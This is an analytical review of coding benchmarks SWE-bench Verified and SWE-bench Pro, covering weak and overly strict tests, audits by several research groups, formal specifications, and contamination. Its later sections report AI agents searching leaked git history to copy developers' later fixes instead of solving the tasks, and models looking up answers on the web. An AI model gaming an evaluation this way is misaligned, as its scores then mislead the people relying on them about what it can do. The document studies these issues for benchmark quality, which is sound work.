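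The paper's best-known result is that the agent's score on the original set falls from 12.47% to 3.97%. (One passage gives 5.49%, but 91 correct patches out of 2,294 tasks is 3.97%.) The 78 wrong patches in the first three rows account for 3.4 points of that drop, which is less than half. Another 3.6 points come from the 82 patches with a given-away solution. The remaining 1.5 points come from 35 patches that the leaderboard counted as resolved but whose logs did not show that every test had passed.

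Solutions given away in the task are a separate problem. In one SymPy issue, the user had found the fix and pasted the code into the report. An agent that copies it submits a correct patch, but its success is little evidence that it could have found the repair itself. This differs from remembering a solution from training, because the answer is in the task. Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions in the issue comments, on the grounds that models receive them. The standard task leaves the comments out, so a solution that appeared only there would not have helped. They don't say how many of the 82 appeared only in the comments.

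Judging patches by reading them can be unreliable. One of the wrong fixes that Aleithan and colleagues describe comes from Django, where the issue asked for a way to iterate over an OrderedSet in reverse. An OrderedSet keeps its items as the keys of a dictionary. They write that the gold patch reverses the entire dictionary while the agent's patch reverses only its keys, so the outputs differ. But in Python, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as they describe them should do the same thing. Running both patches would have shown whether the outputs differ.

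Professional developers also disagree about such cases. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers check patches. In one of these studies, 35 developers judged 189 patches written by older repair programs. Each patch received five judgements, and all five agreed for only 118 patches.

### Running more tests

A failing test is harder to dispute than a reader's opinion, and the projects have thousands of tests that the grader never runs. Wang and colleagues ran all of them on the 877 passing patches that three agents produced for Verified. They ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces, and reran the deciding tests 20 times with the gold patch to exclude those that fail at random.

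| Agent | Patches that passed | Failed the project's other tests | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |

In total, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) broke something that the developers had written tests for. In one Django task about an older format for session data, CodeStory's patch wrote data that Django's existing function for reading that format couldn't decode. A test caught this, but it is in a file that the grader doesn't run. Running such tests too should be easy, at least in principle, because they already exist. However, grading would take longer, and someone would have to exclude the tests that don't concern behaviour.

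Existing tests can't find faults that no developer thought of, so other researchers have had language models write new tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the issue, the code and the original tests, and asked it for more tests. When an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results on a new test, two of the authors checked the case by hand. In one seaborn task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. In the original test, the x and y values were missing from the same rows. The agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately, so it passed that test but raised an error when only x had missing values.

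One study found 26 tasks in Verified whose tests were too weak. New tests for these tasks rejected 92 of the 584 agent patches that had previously passed, or 15.7%. This percentage covers only tasks already known to have weak tests, though people sometimes quote it as if it described the whole benchmark.

Another 79 false passes on Verified came from errors in the grader's parsers. When Django printed a description between a test's name and its result, the old parser could mistake the description for the name, and it recorded one test as "Regression for #9362". Correcting the parsers changed the test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks. Such errors usually lower an agent's score. They could also raise it, probably because a test the parser had misread when the lists were compiled was missing from them under its proper name, so a patch could break that test without penalty. Yu, Zhu and colleagues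 rechecked only patches that had passed, so they couldn't find any that the old parser had wrongly failed.

The new tests and the corrected parsers together showed that 169 passing patches on Verified were wrong, including two that both methods caught. The total of 345 wrong patches also includes 176 from SWE-bench Lite, which shares some tasks with Verified. The 45 scores on the study's Verified leaderboard correspond to about 7,500 passing patches, of which the 169 are roughly 2.3%.

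This low figure reflects the limits of GPT-4o's tests as much as the quality of the patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), by the same first author with a different team, used GPT-5 and added a second stage. In this stage, the model writes a deliberately wrong patch that still passes the tests, and then writes a test that catches it. For example, one Astropy task involves reading the word "NO" in any mixture of capitals. The model wrote a patch that accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", which passed because the existing tests covered only the first two.

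These stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 entries for Verified. The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches. Tests can find only the faults they trigger, so a low count is weak evidence that the patches are correct. Stricter tests may also reject correct patches, so a high count may overstate the number of faulty ones.

### Different from the gold patch, or wrong?

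All of these new tests derive their expected results from the gold patch in some way. That is reasonable when the issue specifies what the program should do, but often the issue leaves room for several acceptable solutions, and the gold patch is only one of them.

A Matplotlib task shows how hard it can be to judge whether a patch is wrong. Users couldn't save certain figures to a file because Python couldn't save their canvases, the objects that draw them on the screen. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out when saving, and the figure has no canvas after it is loaded again. The developers' patch also leaves the canvas out, but makes one available after loading. The issue doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas, and Wang and colleagues decided that they couldn't tell whether CodeStory's patch was wrong.

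They met this problem constantly. To find such differences, they had given GPT-4o mini an agent's patch and the gold patch, and asked it for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%), including 215 that the projects' own tests hadn't caught. They then examined a sample of 77 by hand:

- 22 were wrong. Half of these, including the SymPy patch, broke something that had worked before.
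- 4 were right. In two cases the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour, and in the other two the gold patch had changed something unrelated to the issue.
- 51 were impossible to decide from the issue and the code.

From the 22, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (the abstract says 6.2). The calculation applies the sample's share of wrong patches, 28.6%, to all 260 and adds the 23 patches that had failed the projects' tests without being among the 260:

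(0.286 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 0.11

This estimate counts every undecided patch as right. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The share of passing patches that are wrong could therefore be anywhere from one in nine to nearly one in three. More tests wouldn't narrow that range much, because someone would still have to decide what the users had wanted.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 Verified tasks, and 85.0% of the model's patches passed. For each passing patch, a second language model then tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the gold patch would pass. *SWE-PROOF* counted the patch as wrong whenever the second model succeeded, which lowered the score to 58.2%.

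The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues report this as 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the difference between the two scores, so it is a percentage of all 500 tasks. The 31.5% is close to the 29.6% of patches that Wang and colleagues found to behave differently, as expected, because the two figures measure nearly the same thing. It shouldn't be compared with their 11.0%. If the 134 patches were like the 77 that Wang and colleagues examined, only about 38 would be clearly wrong, or 9% of those that passed. A newer model may make different mistakes, however.

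The other audits fall in between. Aleithan and colleagues accepted 76 patches on the original set that solved the problem differently from the gold patch, and 15 that they thought were more thorough. But they also counted a patch as suspicious if it changed a different file, though such a patch can still be good. Yu, Zhu and colleagues relied on two people to judge each discrepancy.

Yu, Cao and colleagues had their model loosen any test that seemed tied to the gold patch, such as one that required the exact wording of an error message. They inspected all 500 tasks by hand and still found such tests in 53 of them. They corrected these tests before calculating their results. Leaving out those 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 (15.2%).

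They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not of valid patches. The number of valid patches that the corrected tests still reject is unknown. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches, but only to sort them by type of error, and none of the categories was for correct patches.

One of the paper's examples is debatable. A Django task was to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' gold patch converts the password to text first, as a careful programmer might well do. Agents had submitted 25 patches without this conversion, and they all fail if the password is a number. But as the paper summarizes it, the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so it is unclear whether an agent is wrong to assume that a password is text. Counting these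 25 patches as wrong noticeably raises the total.

### The share of passes that are wrong, and the share of wrong patches that pass

To make the results for Verified comparable, the last column of the table gives each group's result as a share of the passing patches that the group examined.

| Audit | Passing patches | What the count includes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112 | judged wrong or incomplete by readers | 25 | 22.3% |
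| Wang and colleagues | 877 | fail the project's other tests | 68 | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | wrong, estimated from a sample | about 97 | 11.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | behave differently from the gold patch | 260 | 29.6% |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | about 7,500 | fail new tests or corrected parsers | 169 | 2.3% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | fail stronger new tests | 2,184 | 19.8% |
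| Ma and colleagues | 425 | behave differently from the gold patch | 134 | 31.5% |

The rows come from different agents, but the counts are not fully independent, because wrong patches from dozens of agents can pass the same weak test.

None of these percentages says how good the tests are at catching wrong patches. For that we would need the share of wrong patches that pass, which is a different quantity. Let w be the number of wrong patches that pass, c the number of correct patches that pass, and r the number of wrong patches that the grader rejects. Then:

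share of passing patches that are wrong = w / (w + c)

share of wrong patches that pass = w / (w + r)

The audits examined only patches that had passed, so they estimate the share of passing patches that are wrong. The share of wrong patches that pass also depends on r, the overall pass rate. The three agents that Wang and colleagues studied made 1,500 attempts, of which 877 passed and 623 failed. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that 97 of the passes were wrong and that every failed attempt was a wrong patch. Then 11% of passing patches were wrong (97 of 877), and 13% of wrong patches passed (97 of 720).

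If an agent passes 95% of the 500 tasks, as the best did in 2026, and 11% of its passes are also wrong, then 52 wrong patches pass and only 25 fail. The tests would therefore let through 68% of its wrong patches. Nobody has measured the 11% for such an agent, and it may well make fewer mistakes. Still, the calculation shows why weak tests matter more as scores approach 100%. So few patches fail that even a small share of false passes can outnumber them.

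You need the first quantity to correct a score. If an agent scores 80% and a tenth of its passing patches are wrong, its corrected score is 72%, ignoring any correct patches that the grader rejected. You need the second to decide whether the tests are a good enough filter, for example before merging an agent's patches without review.

### Do the agents change places?

False passes would inflate the scores without affecting comparisons between agents if they added the same number of points for every agent. Yu, Zhu and colleagues report that 24.4% of the entries for Verified changed rank, while Yu, Cao and colleagues report that all of the top 30 did, which seems contradictory at first.

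The 24.4% of entries that changed place were 11 of 45, and every change was between entries that had been at most one percentage point apart. Amazon's agent, for example, had been first with 55.0%, and an agent called devlo had 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

The changes with the stronger tests were larger. The leader, an agent called TRAE with a model from ByteDance, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The agent in second place lost only 12.0 points and took the lead. To summarise such changes, Yu, Cao and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If dᵢ is the number of places that entry i moves and n is the number of entries, it is:

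ρ = 1 − 6 · Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The reported value for the top 30 entries is 0.82. But these entries all started within 8.4 points of each other, so small differences in how many points each one lost could reorder them.

The paper also has results for 29 models in mini-SWE-agent, with scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. The same tests hardly changed the order of these models. No model moved more than three places, and the formula gives 0.99. The ten best models each lost 15 to 19 points. No entry in either list overtook another that had led it by more than 4 points.

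False passes can account for a lead of two or three points, but so can differences in scaffold and variation between runs. They don't overturn larger differences, so the scores are still mostly usable for deciding which of two models is better. The scores are not a reliable measure of how many bugs a model can fix, because a model that scores 75% may have correctly fixed only 60%.

### Would formal specifications close the gap?

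Any finite list of tests leaves some inputs untried. A formal specification instead states, in a language a computer can check, what must be true of the result for every permitted input. A program called a verifier then checks a proof that the code meets the specification.

Ma and colleagues built such specifications for all 500 Verified tasks. In one task, a Matplotlib chart cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the result to be the smallest box that contains every point, so each side must touch at least one of them. The proof covers every possible set of points, whereas a test would try only a few.

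Proving anything about an entire project would be impractical, so the specification covers only the code that the repair changes. For each existing function that this code calls, the specification includes an axiom, a statement about the function that is assumed without proof. Ma and colleagues checked the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help and scored its patches twice, once with the hidden tests alone and once with those tests plus a second check. The formal results below are averages over three verifiers. EARS is a structured way of writing requirements in ordinary English.

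| What the agent had | Tests alone | With the second check | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% | search for differences |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% | proof |
| A correct EARS specification | 97.8% | 80.0% | search for differences |
| Its own formal specification | 84.8% | 84.7% | proof |
| Its own EARS specification | 84.2% | 57.2% | search for differences |

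Ma and colleagues' results are good evidence that a correct specification helps the agent a great deal, raising its score on the hidden tests by about 10 points. Part of this gain comes from showing the agent which functions to change, but most of it remains when they compare it with an agent that knew the location and had no specification. Their own conclusion is slightly different. They argue that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct, because the score with a proof is almost as high as the score without one.

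The claim about the gap is weaker, because the second check differs between rows. The patches written from English specifications had to survive a search for any difference from the gold patch. Those written from formal specifications had to satisfy a proof, and a majority of three language models had to agree that the Python patch matched the code in the proof. A proof is stronger than a search, but only for the behaviour that the specification covers. A fair comparison would need the same search on both groups of patches, and the paper doesn't report one.

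In the fourth row, the agent wrote its own formal specification, and adding the proof lowered its score by only 0.1 points. A drop this small doesn't show that the patches are right, though by the paper's reasoning the gap had closed here too. Nearly every patch passes this kind of check, and an agent that misunderstands an issue can write the same misunderstanding into its specification and then prove that its patch satisfies it. Ma and colleagues also had language models examine these specifications, and about half of those for patches that passed the tests were faulty. Usually the faulty ones described only part of what the issue required.

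Someone therefore has to supply a good specification. In this experiment, the language model that wrote the correct specifications had access to the gold patch, the test patch and the lists of graded tests. The specifications also had to agree with how the repaired code behaves, so where an issue leaves a choice open, they can require the option the developers chose. This is fairer to the agent than a hidden test, because the agent can read the requirement before it starts. A new bug, however, has no gold patch. When the agent had only the issue and the code, 56% of the specifications it wrote passed the examination.

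## Correct patches that fail: OpenAI's 2026 audit

One new test can expose a false pass. False fails are harder to establish, because a correct patch that the grader rejects looks just like a wrong one in the results. Someone has to read the issue and decide whether the tests require more than the issue describes.

OpenAI had engineers do this for 138 of the 500 tasks (27.6%) and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026. It chose the tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, twice as many as in 2024, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI gives its findings as percentages of the 138 tasks, which correspond to the counts below.

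| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a detail the issue leaves open | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the issue doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All flawed tasks | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

In its summary, OpenAI says that all 82 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. But later it says that the tasks have serious faults in their tests or descriptions, which make them "extremely difficult or impossible". The first description clearly fits the 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests, but OpenAI doesn't explain what was wrong with the other seven.

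### A function name missing from the issue

Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. The task pylint-4551 comes from an issue titled *Use Python type hints for UML generation*, in which a user asked for these diagrams to show type hints, the notes in Python code that mark what kind of value a variable should hold. In the user's example, a class has an argument `a` marked as text, and the diagram should show something like `a : String`.

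The developers wrote a new function, `get_annotation`, to read the hints. Their tests import it by name, but that name isn't in the issue. An agent could add the same logic to an existing function, or call its new function something else, and the diagrams would still be right. But Python can't load the test file if `get_annotation` doesn't exist, so none of its tests run, and the grader counts them all as failed.

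The 2023 filter against import errors should have removed this task. *SWE-rebench* (2025), a later project that collects tasks automatically, points out that for some repositories, SWE-bench ran pytest with a setting that hides error details. The log could therefore show that a file had failed without showing why. This probably explains how pylint-4551 got through the filter, though *SWE-rebench* doesn't discuss this task. *SWE-rebench* runs its own tests with the details switched on. It labels the affected tasks rather than removing them, because an import error can be the bug that the issue reports.

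The three annotators in the 2024 review could see the import in the test patch, but none gave the tests a label above 1. They may have thought that most solutions would include a function with that name, or they may not have noticed a change to one import line.

The audit gives a rough idea of how often the 2024 annotators missed such faults. The review removed about 1,160 tasks. Even if all of those were faulty, there were at most about 1,242 faulty tasks in the sample, counting the 82 that survived. If each annotator missed a fault with probability m, independently of the others, then:

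m³ ≥ 82 / 1,242 ≈ 0.066, so m ≥ 0.40

So each annotator would have missed at least 40% of the faults. The real figure is probably higher, since some of the removed tasks were sound. But the annotators may have missed the same faults for the same reasons, and the 2026 reviewers may have had stricter standards.

### Three issues, one description

The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. It concerns `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that solves xⁿ ≡ a (mod p) by finding values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function didn't return it. The user's example was `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Fixing this takes little more than checking whether p divides a.

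The developers' pull request also fixed two other issues with the function and made it work when p is not a prime number, which is a much larger job. For example, x² ≡ 1 (mod 15) has four solutions, 1, 4, 11 and 14, which a program can find by solving the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 and then combining the results. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the task description mentions only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests for the other two.

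The agent should have received all three issues under the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues describe, because the pull request has "Fixes" before each issue number. The task included only the last one. This would happen if the script stored one issue number per keyword, so that each "Fixes" replaced the one before it. If so, other tasks may have the same fault, and a program could find them by comparing the pull requests with the task descriptions.

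Unrelated tests can also get into a task through the repository's history. According to *SWE-rebench*, SWE-bench built its patches by comparing the code at the start of a pull request with the code after the merge. If the developers merged other work in between, the comparison could include that work and its tests. The 2024 review excluded another SymPy task, sympy-14821, for this reason.

### What a score above 84% means

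If 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, the other 418 make up 83.6% of the set. An agent that scores above 83.6% must have passed some of the flawed tasks, at least R − 418 of them if it resolved R tasks in total.

| Result | Tasks resolved | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | about 405 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9% | about 470 | 52 |
| Claude Fable 5, 95.0% | 475 | 57 |
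| Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, 97.0% | 485 | 67 |

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to the system card Anthropic published on 7 April, six weeks after OpenAI's audit. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so it was reasonable then to suspect that progress had slowed because agents were running out of fair tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible, and had earlier left an analysis of such scores unpublished because they seemed certain to level off well below 100%.

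So 84% was not a hard limit. Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. An agent can pass a flawed task by making the same choice as the developers, perhaps because the surrounding code suggests it. For instance, Pyreverse already had a function called `get_visibility`, which makes `get_annotation` a fairly natural name. An agent may also remember the developers' fix from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI thought it had done so this way. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

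The 59.4% also can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI selected the tasks by how inconsistently models performed on them, and unfair tests are one cause of inconsistent performance. A much smaller share of the other 362 tasks is probably faulty. OpenAI didn't audit those tasks, so if its judgements are right, at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

Those judgements may be stricter than others. Brand and Denain found only 35% of their 40 unresolved tasks invalid. Their tasks were at least as hard as OpenAI's, so one would expect a similar share of faults. But they set out to call a task invalid only in clear cases, while OpenAI had six or more people look for faults in each. OpenAI's announcement names only a few of the 82 tasks, which makes it difficult for others to resolve the disagreement.

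### Loosening the tests

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks. They gave each model the issue and the hidden tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write after reading only the issue would pass the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. They counted a task's tests as too strict only if both models answered no.

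They first tried this on tasks with known answers. The judges flagged 100 of 112 tasks that human reviewers had found too strict, and 4 of 94 that seemed fair. On Verified, they flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%), including 58% of the tasks estimated to take over an hour to fix. The top 30 leaderboard entries resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

That gap could simply mean that the judges had flagged hard tasks. So Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tasks' tests, and regraded patches that had failed only FAIL_TO_PASS tests. The loosened tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the gold patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. As a control, they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

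| | Flagged tasks | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with patches to regrade | 108 | 79 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 417 |
| Patches that passed the loosened tests | 1,331 (61%) | 120 (29%) |
| Tasks where no patch passed | 22 | 60 |

One of the flagged tasks, pylint-4661, has a misleading description. The issue is a request for Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory, and it gives `~/.local/share/` as the standard place. The developers put the data in the cache directory instead, and their test requires that location. None of the 30 entries resolved this task, but all 30 patches passed once the test accepted other sensible locations. In django-11790, a login form had lost its limit on username length. The test requires the limit to be the number 255, so it rejects patches that store the text "255", although the resulting web page is identical. Of the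 23 failed patches, 22 passed the loosened test.

If all 1,331 patches were correct, each entry would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit, which the control results support. Most of the 120 control patches that passed came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of these and found that, for four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Loosening a test to prevent false fails can therefore cause false passes. The new test for pylint-4661 would accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location for temporary files that nothing in the issue supports.

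Subtracting the 29% control rate from the 61% gives a rough lower figure of 32%, which is about 700 patches, or 23 tasks per entry. The true rate of false fails on these tasks may well lie between 32% and 61%, but the subtraction assumes that loosening lets through as many wrong patches on flagged tasks as on the others.

False fails partly offset the false passes described in the previous section. The stronger tests from Yu, Cao and colleagues rejected an average of 73 passing patches per entry on a similar list of 30, while the loosened tests here accept an average of 44 failed ones. If both averages were accurate, the corrected scores would be about 6 points lower than the published ones. But both are probably too high, and the two kinds of error affect different tasks, so a score can be roughly correct even if it counts the wrong bugs as fixed.

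### Withdrawal and repairs

OpenAI also found evidence that models had memorised some of the tasks. It concluded from this and the audit that higher scores on Verified no longer reflected real improvements in programming ability. It stopped reporting these scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro until better benchmarks were available.

Other organizations continued to publish Verified results, including Anthropic until July and Vals AI until September. Epoch AI still does, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The SWE-bench team kept Verified on its leaderboard and continued to maintain the grader.

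The SWE-bench team has also repaired individual tasks over the years, mostly to fix faults in the test environment. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found three Astropy tasks that all eight agents it studied had failed for the same reason. In one, every agent passed all the tests, but the grader marked the task unresolved. In the other two, the tests didn't start properly. The team confirmed all three faults and had fixed the first by the time the paper was submitted.

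New faults of this kind appear as software and websites change. In May 2026, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) described two more on Verified. The tests for a Sphinx task depend on a web page that now blocks the request. In a Django task, some PASS_TO_PASS tests fail even with the gold patch because of a problem in how Django and its database shut down after the tests. Laguna's developers changed the Sphinx task to avoid this failure. Such repairs make the benchmark fairer, but developers may then be testing on slightly different versions of it.

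None of this helps with pylint-4551, where the environment works and the test works as intended. Someone has to either loosen the test or add the missing name to the description. *SWE-rebench V2* takes the second approach and adds hints about the names the tests require. These hints can't cause a wrong patch to pass, but they give the agent part of the solution.

### SWE-bench Pro had the same problem

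SWE-bench Pro also takes its tasks from real code changes, but the changes are larger and come from projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its public part has 731 tasks. Each has a written list of requirements and a description of any new functions, which should prevent cases like `get_annotation`.

A day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of its tasks, chosen at random and checked with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task asked for users to be able to register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task had a test that required a wrong answer. The code had to check whether a value was absent from a list, and the test expected "false" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, which does not contain 3. The original developers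 had made this mistake and fixed it after the change that became the task.

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and published the results in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents that could run the code, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects'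 histories.

Pro's lower figure, 30% against 59.4% for Verified, doesn't show that Pro was better, because the filter covered all of Pro's public tasks, while the Verified audit covered only tasks that o3 found hard. The 16.4% isn't comparable either, since OpenAI never audited the rest of Verified. Aggarwal and Hu used the same method on both sets, and their judges flagged 35% of the Pro tasks as too strict, compared with 23% on Verified. They had no Pro tasks known to be fair, so they couldn't measure how often the judges were wrong there. Still, this is the best direct comparison available, and it suggests that OpenAI had recommended a benchmark with more unfair tests than the one it was abandoning.

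In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) introduced a revised version that repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The description gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
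| The tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or environment affects the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, overstates how flawed SWE-bench Pro was. Just over half of these changes concern the grading program or environment, and many of them only limit which tests the program runs. The problems in the first two rows are the most similar to those OpenAI found in Verified, and they account for 156 tasks, or 21%.

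The most useful part of this revision is a check that the 2024 review of Verified lacked. After engineers rewrote a description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the new description only if this solution passed the hidden tests. An engineer attempting pylint-4551 this way would probably have chosen a different function name and hit the import error.

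Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks in the revised set, all but four. This is consistent with unfair tests having caused most of the remaining failures. But one of the audits looked for faulty tasks by examining the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it was more likely to find faults that affected either of these models than faults that affected only others. The new descriptions also state more of what the tests check, which makes some tasks easier as well as fairer.

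## Solutions the model could already see

In September 2025, researchers reported that some agents had looked up repairs on SWE-bench Verified instead of working them out. In one run, an agent with Claude Sonnet 4 was working on a bug in an old version of pytest. It listed every commit in the repository, including those made after the bug report, learned that later versions already contained a fix, and applied the same fix to the old code.

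The answer can also be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. This is harder to detect because the model can use memorized information without leaving any trace in the trajectory.

### Later commits in the containers

Git, the program that records a repository's history, keeps all commits in a hidden folder next to the code. Going back to an old commit changes the visible files but leaves the later commits in that folder, including the developers' fix. An agent with a shell can read that fix even without internet access. The SWE-bench team had written code to remove the later commits, but it missed some.

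The team said that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and that only recent models seemed to exploit it. This was a rough impression from a quick search, and the team had no automatic way to check old trajectories.

It then rebuilt the containers without the later commits. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training agents, confirms that the images for Verified are now clean. Its own clean-up for training tasks deletes every branch and tag, has git erase the commits that nothing points to, and then checks that no branches or tags remain. The final check matters because the researchers found, 240 steps into an earlier training run, that the clean-up hadn't taken place.

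The best measurements of how much such a leak raises scores come from SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, whose containers had the same fault. Three groups tested models before and after fixing it.

| Benchmark | Model | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | −8.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) |
| Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | −5.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |
| Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | −2.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |
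| Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | −6.9 | *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) |
| Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.7 | *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* |
| Pro | GPT-5.4 | −3.3 | *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* |
| Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | −14.1 | Cursor |
| Pro | Composer 2.5 | −20.7 | Cursor |

Cursor, which makes a coding product, also restricted internet access, so its larger drops partly reflect the loss of answers found on the web. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drops, since its own model, Composer, lost the most.

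Cursor's results also suggest that a model may look up fixes it doesn't need. An agent Cursor built to read trajectories classified 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes as cases where the model had retrieved the fix. Those cases account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14.1 points without access to the answers. If the classifications were right, the model could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks on its own.

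How much a model gains also depends on how readily it inspects the git history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that instructing two Qwen models to do so raised their scores by 17 and 21 points over their results in clean containers. A programmer might well give that instruction in ordinary work, where the history helps show when a bug appeared but doesn't contain the fix.

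These drops can't simply be subtracted from scores on Verified, because its containers were clean before most of these models came out and the agents of 2025 seem to have looked for solutions less often. Scores from shortly before the repair, such as those from Lieret's runs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, are the most open to doubt.

An agent with internet access could still find the pull request on GitHub. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) manually checked for this on SWE-bench tasks in the official containers and found no cases. Web access made up less than 1% of the agents' tool calls. Cursor's figures suggest that this may not hold for every newer model.

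### Patches that match the gold patch

In November 2025, John Yang of the SWE-bench team checked whether any leaderboard submissions were copies of the gold patches. SWE-bench (2025) published his script and results.

The script removes added comments and ignores any file that the gold patch doesn't edit. It counts a match only if every edit in the gold patch, together with the unchanged lines around it, appears word for word in the agent's patch.

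| Set | Average share of exact matches | Range across submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 6.7% (about 34 of 500) | 0–13% |
| Lite | 4% (12 of 300) | 0–11.2% |
| Original | 2.45% (about 56 of 2,294) | 0–4.05% |

The average for Verified leaves out one submission, from an agent called Honeycomb, which matched the gold patch 78.7% of the time. Its match rate was far higher than its resolve rate, even though a patch that matches the gold patch should resolve the task. Yang found that the file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500. On the 500 Verified tasks, only 16 patches matched (3.2%). The extra patches were probably gold patches that someone had included by accident. The team now plans to question any submission with a match rate above 20%.

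This is good evidence that no one on the leaderboard submitted gold patches wholesale, but much weaker evidence about whether models remembered them. In the task astropy-12907, the gold patch changes a single value from `1` to `right`, and anyone who finds the bug will probably write the same line. But a model that remembers a longer fix may rename a variable or add a nearby line, so the script finds no match.

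*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes a different test, in which a model gets the same task in several separate sessions. A memorised fix should be the same each time, while a reasoned one should vary. The Astropy task is a problem for this test too, because its one-line fix would hardly vary whether the model had memorised it or worked it out.

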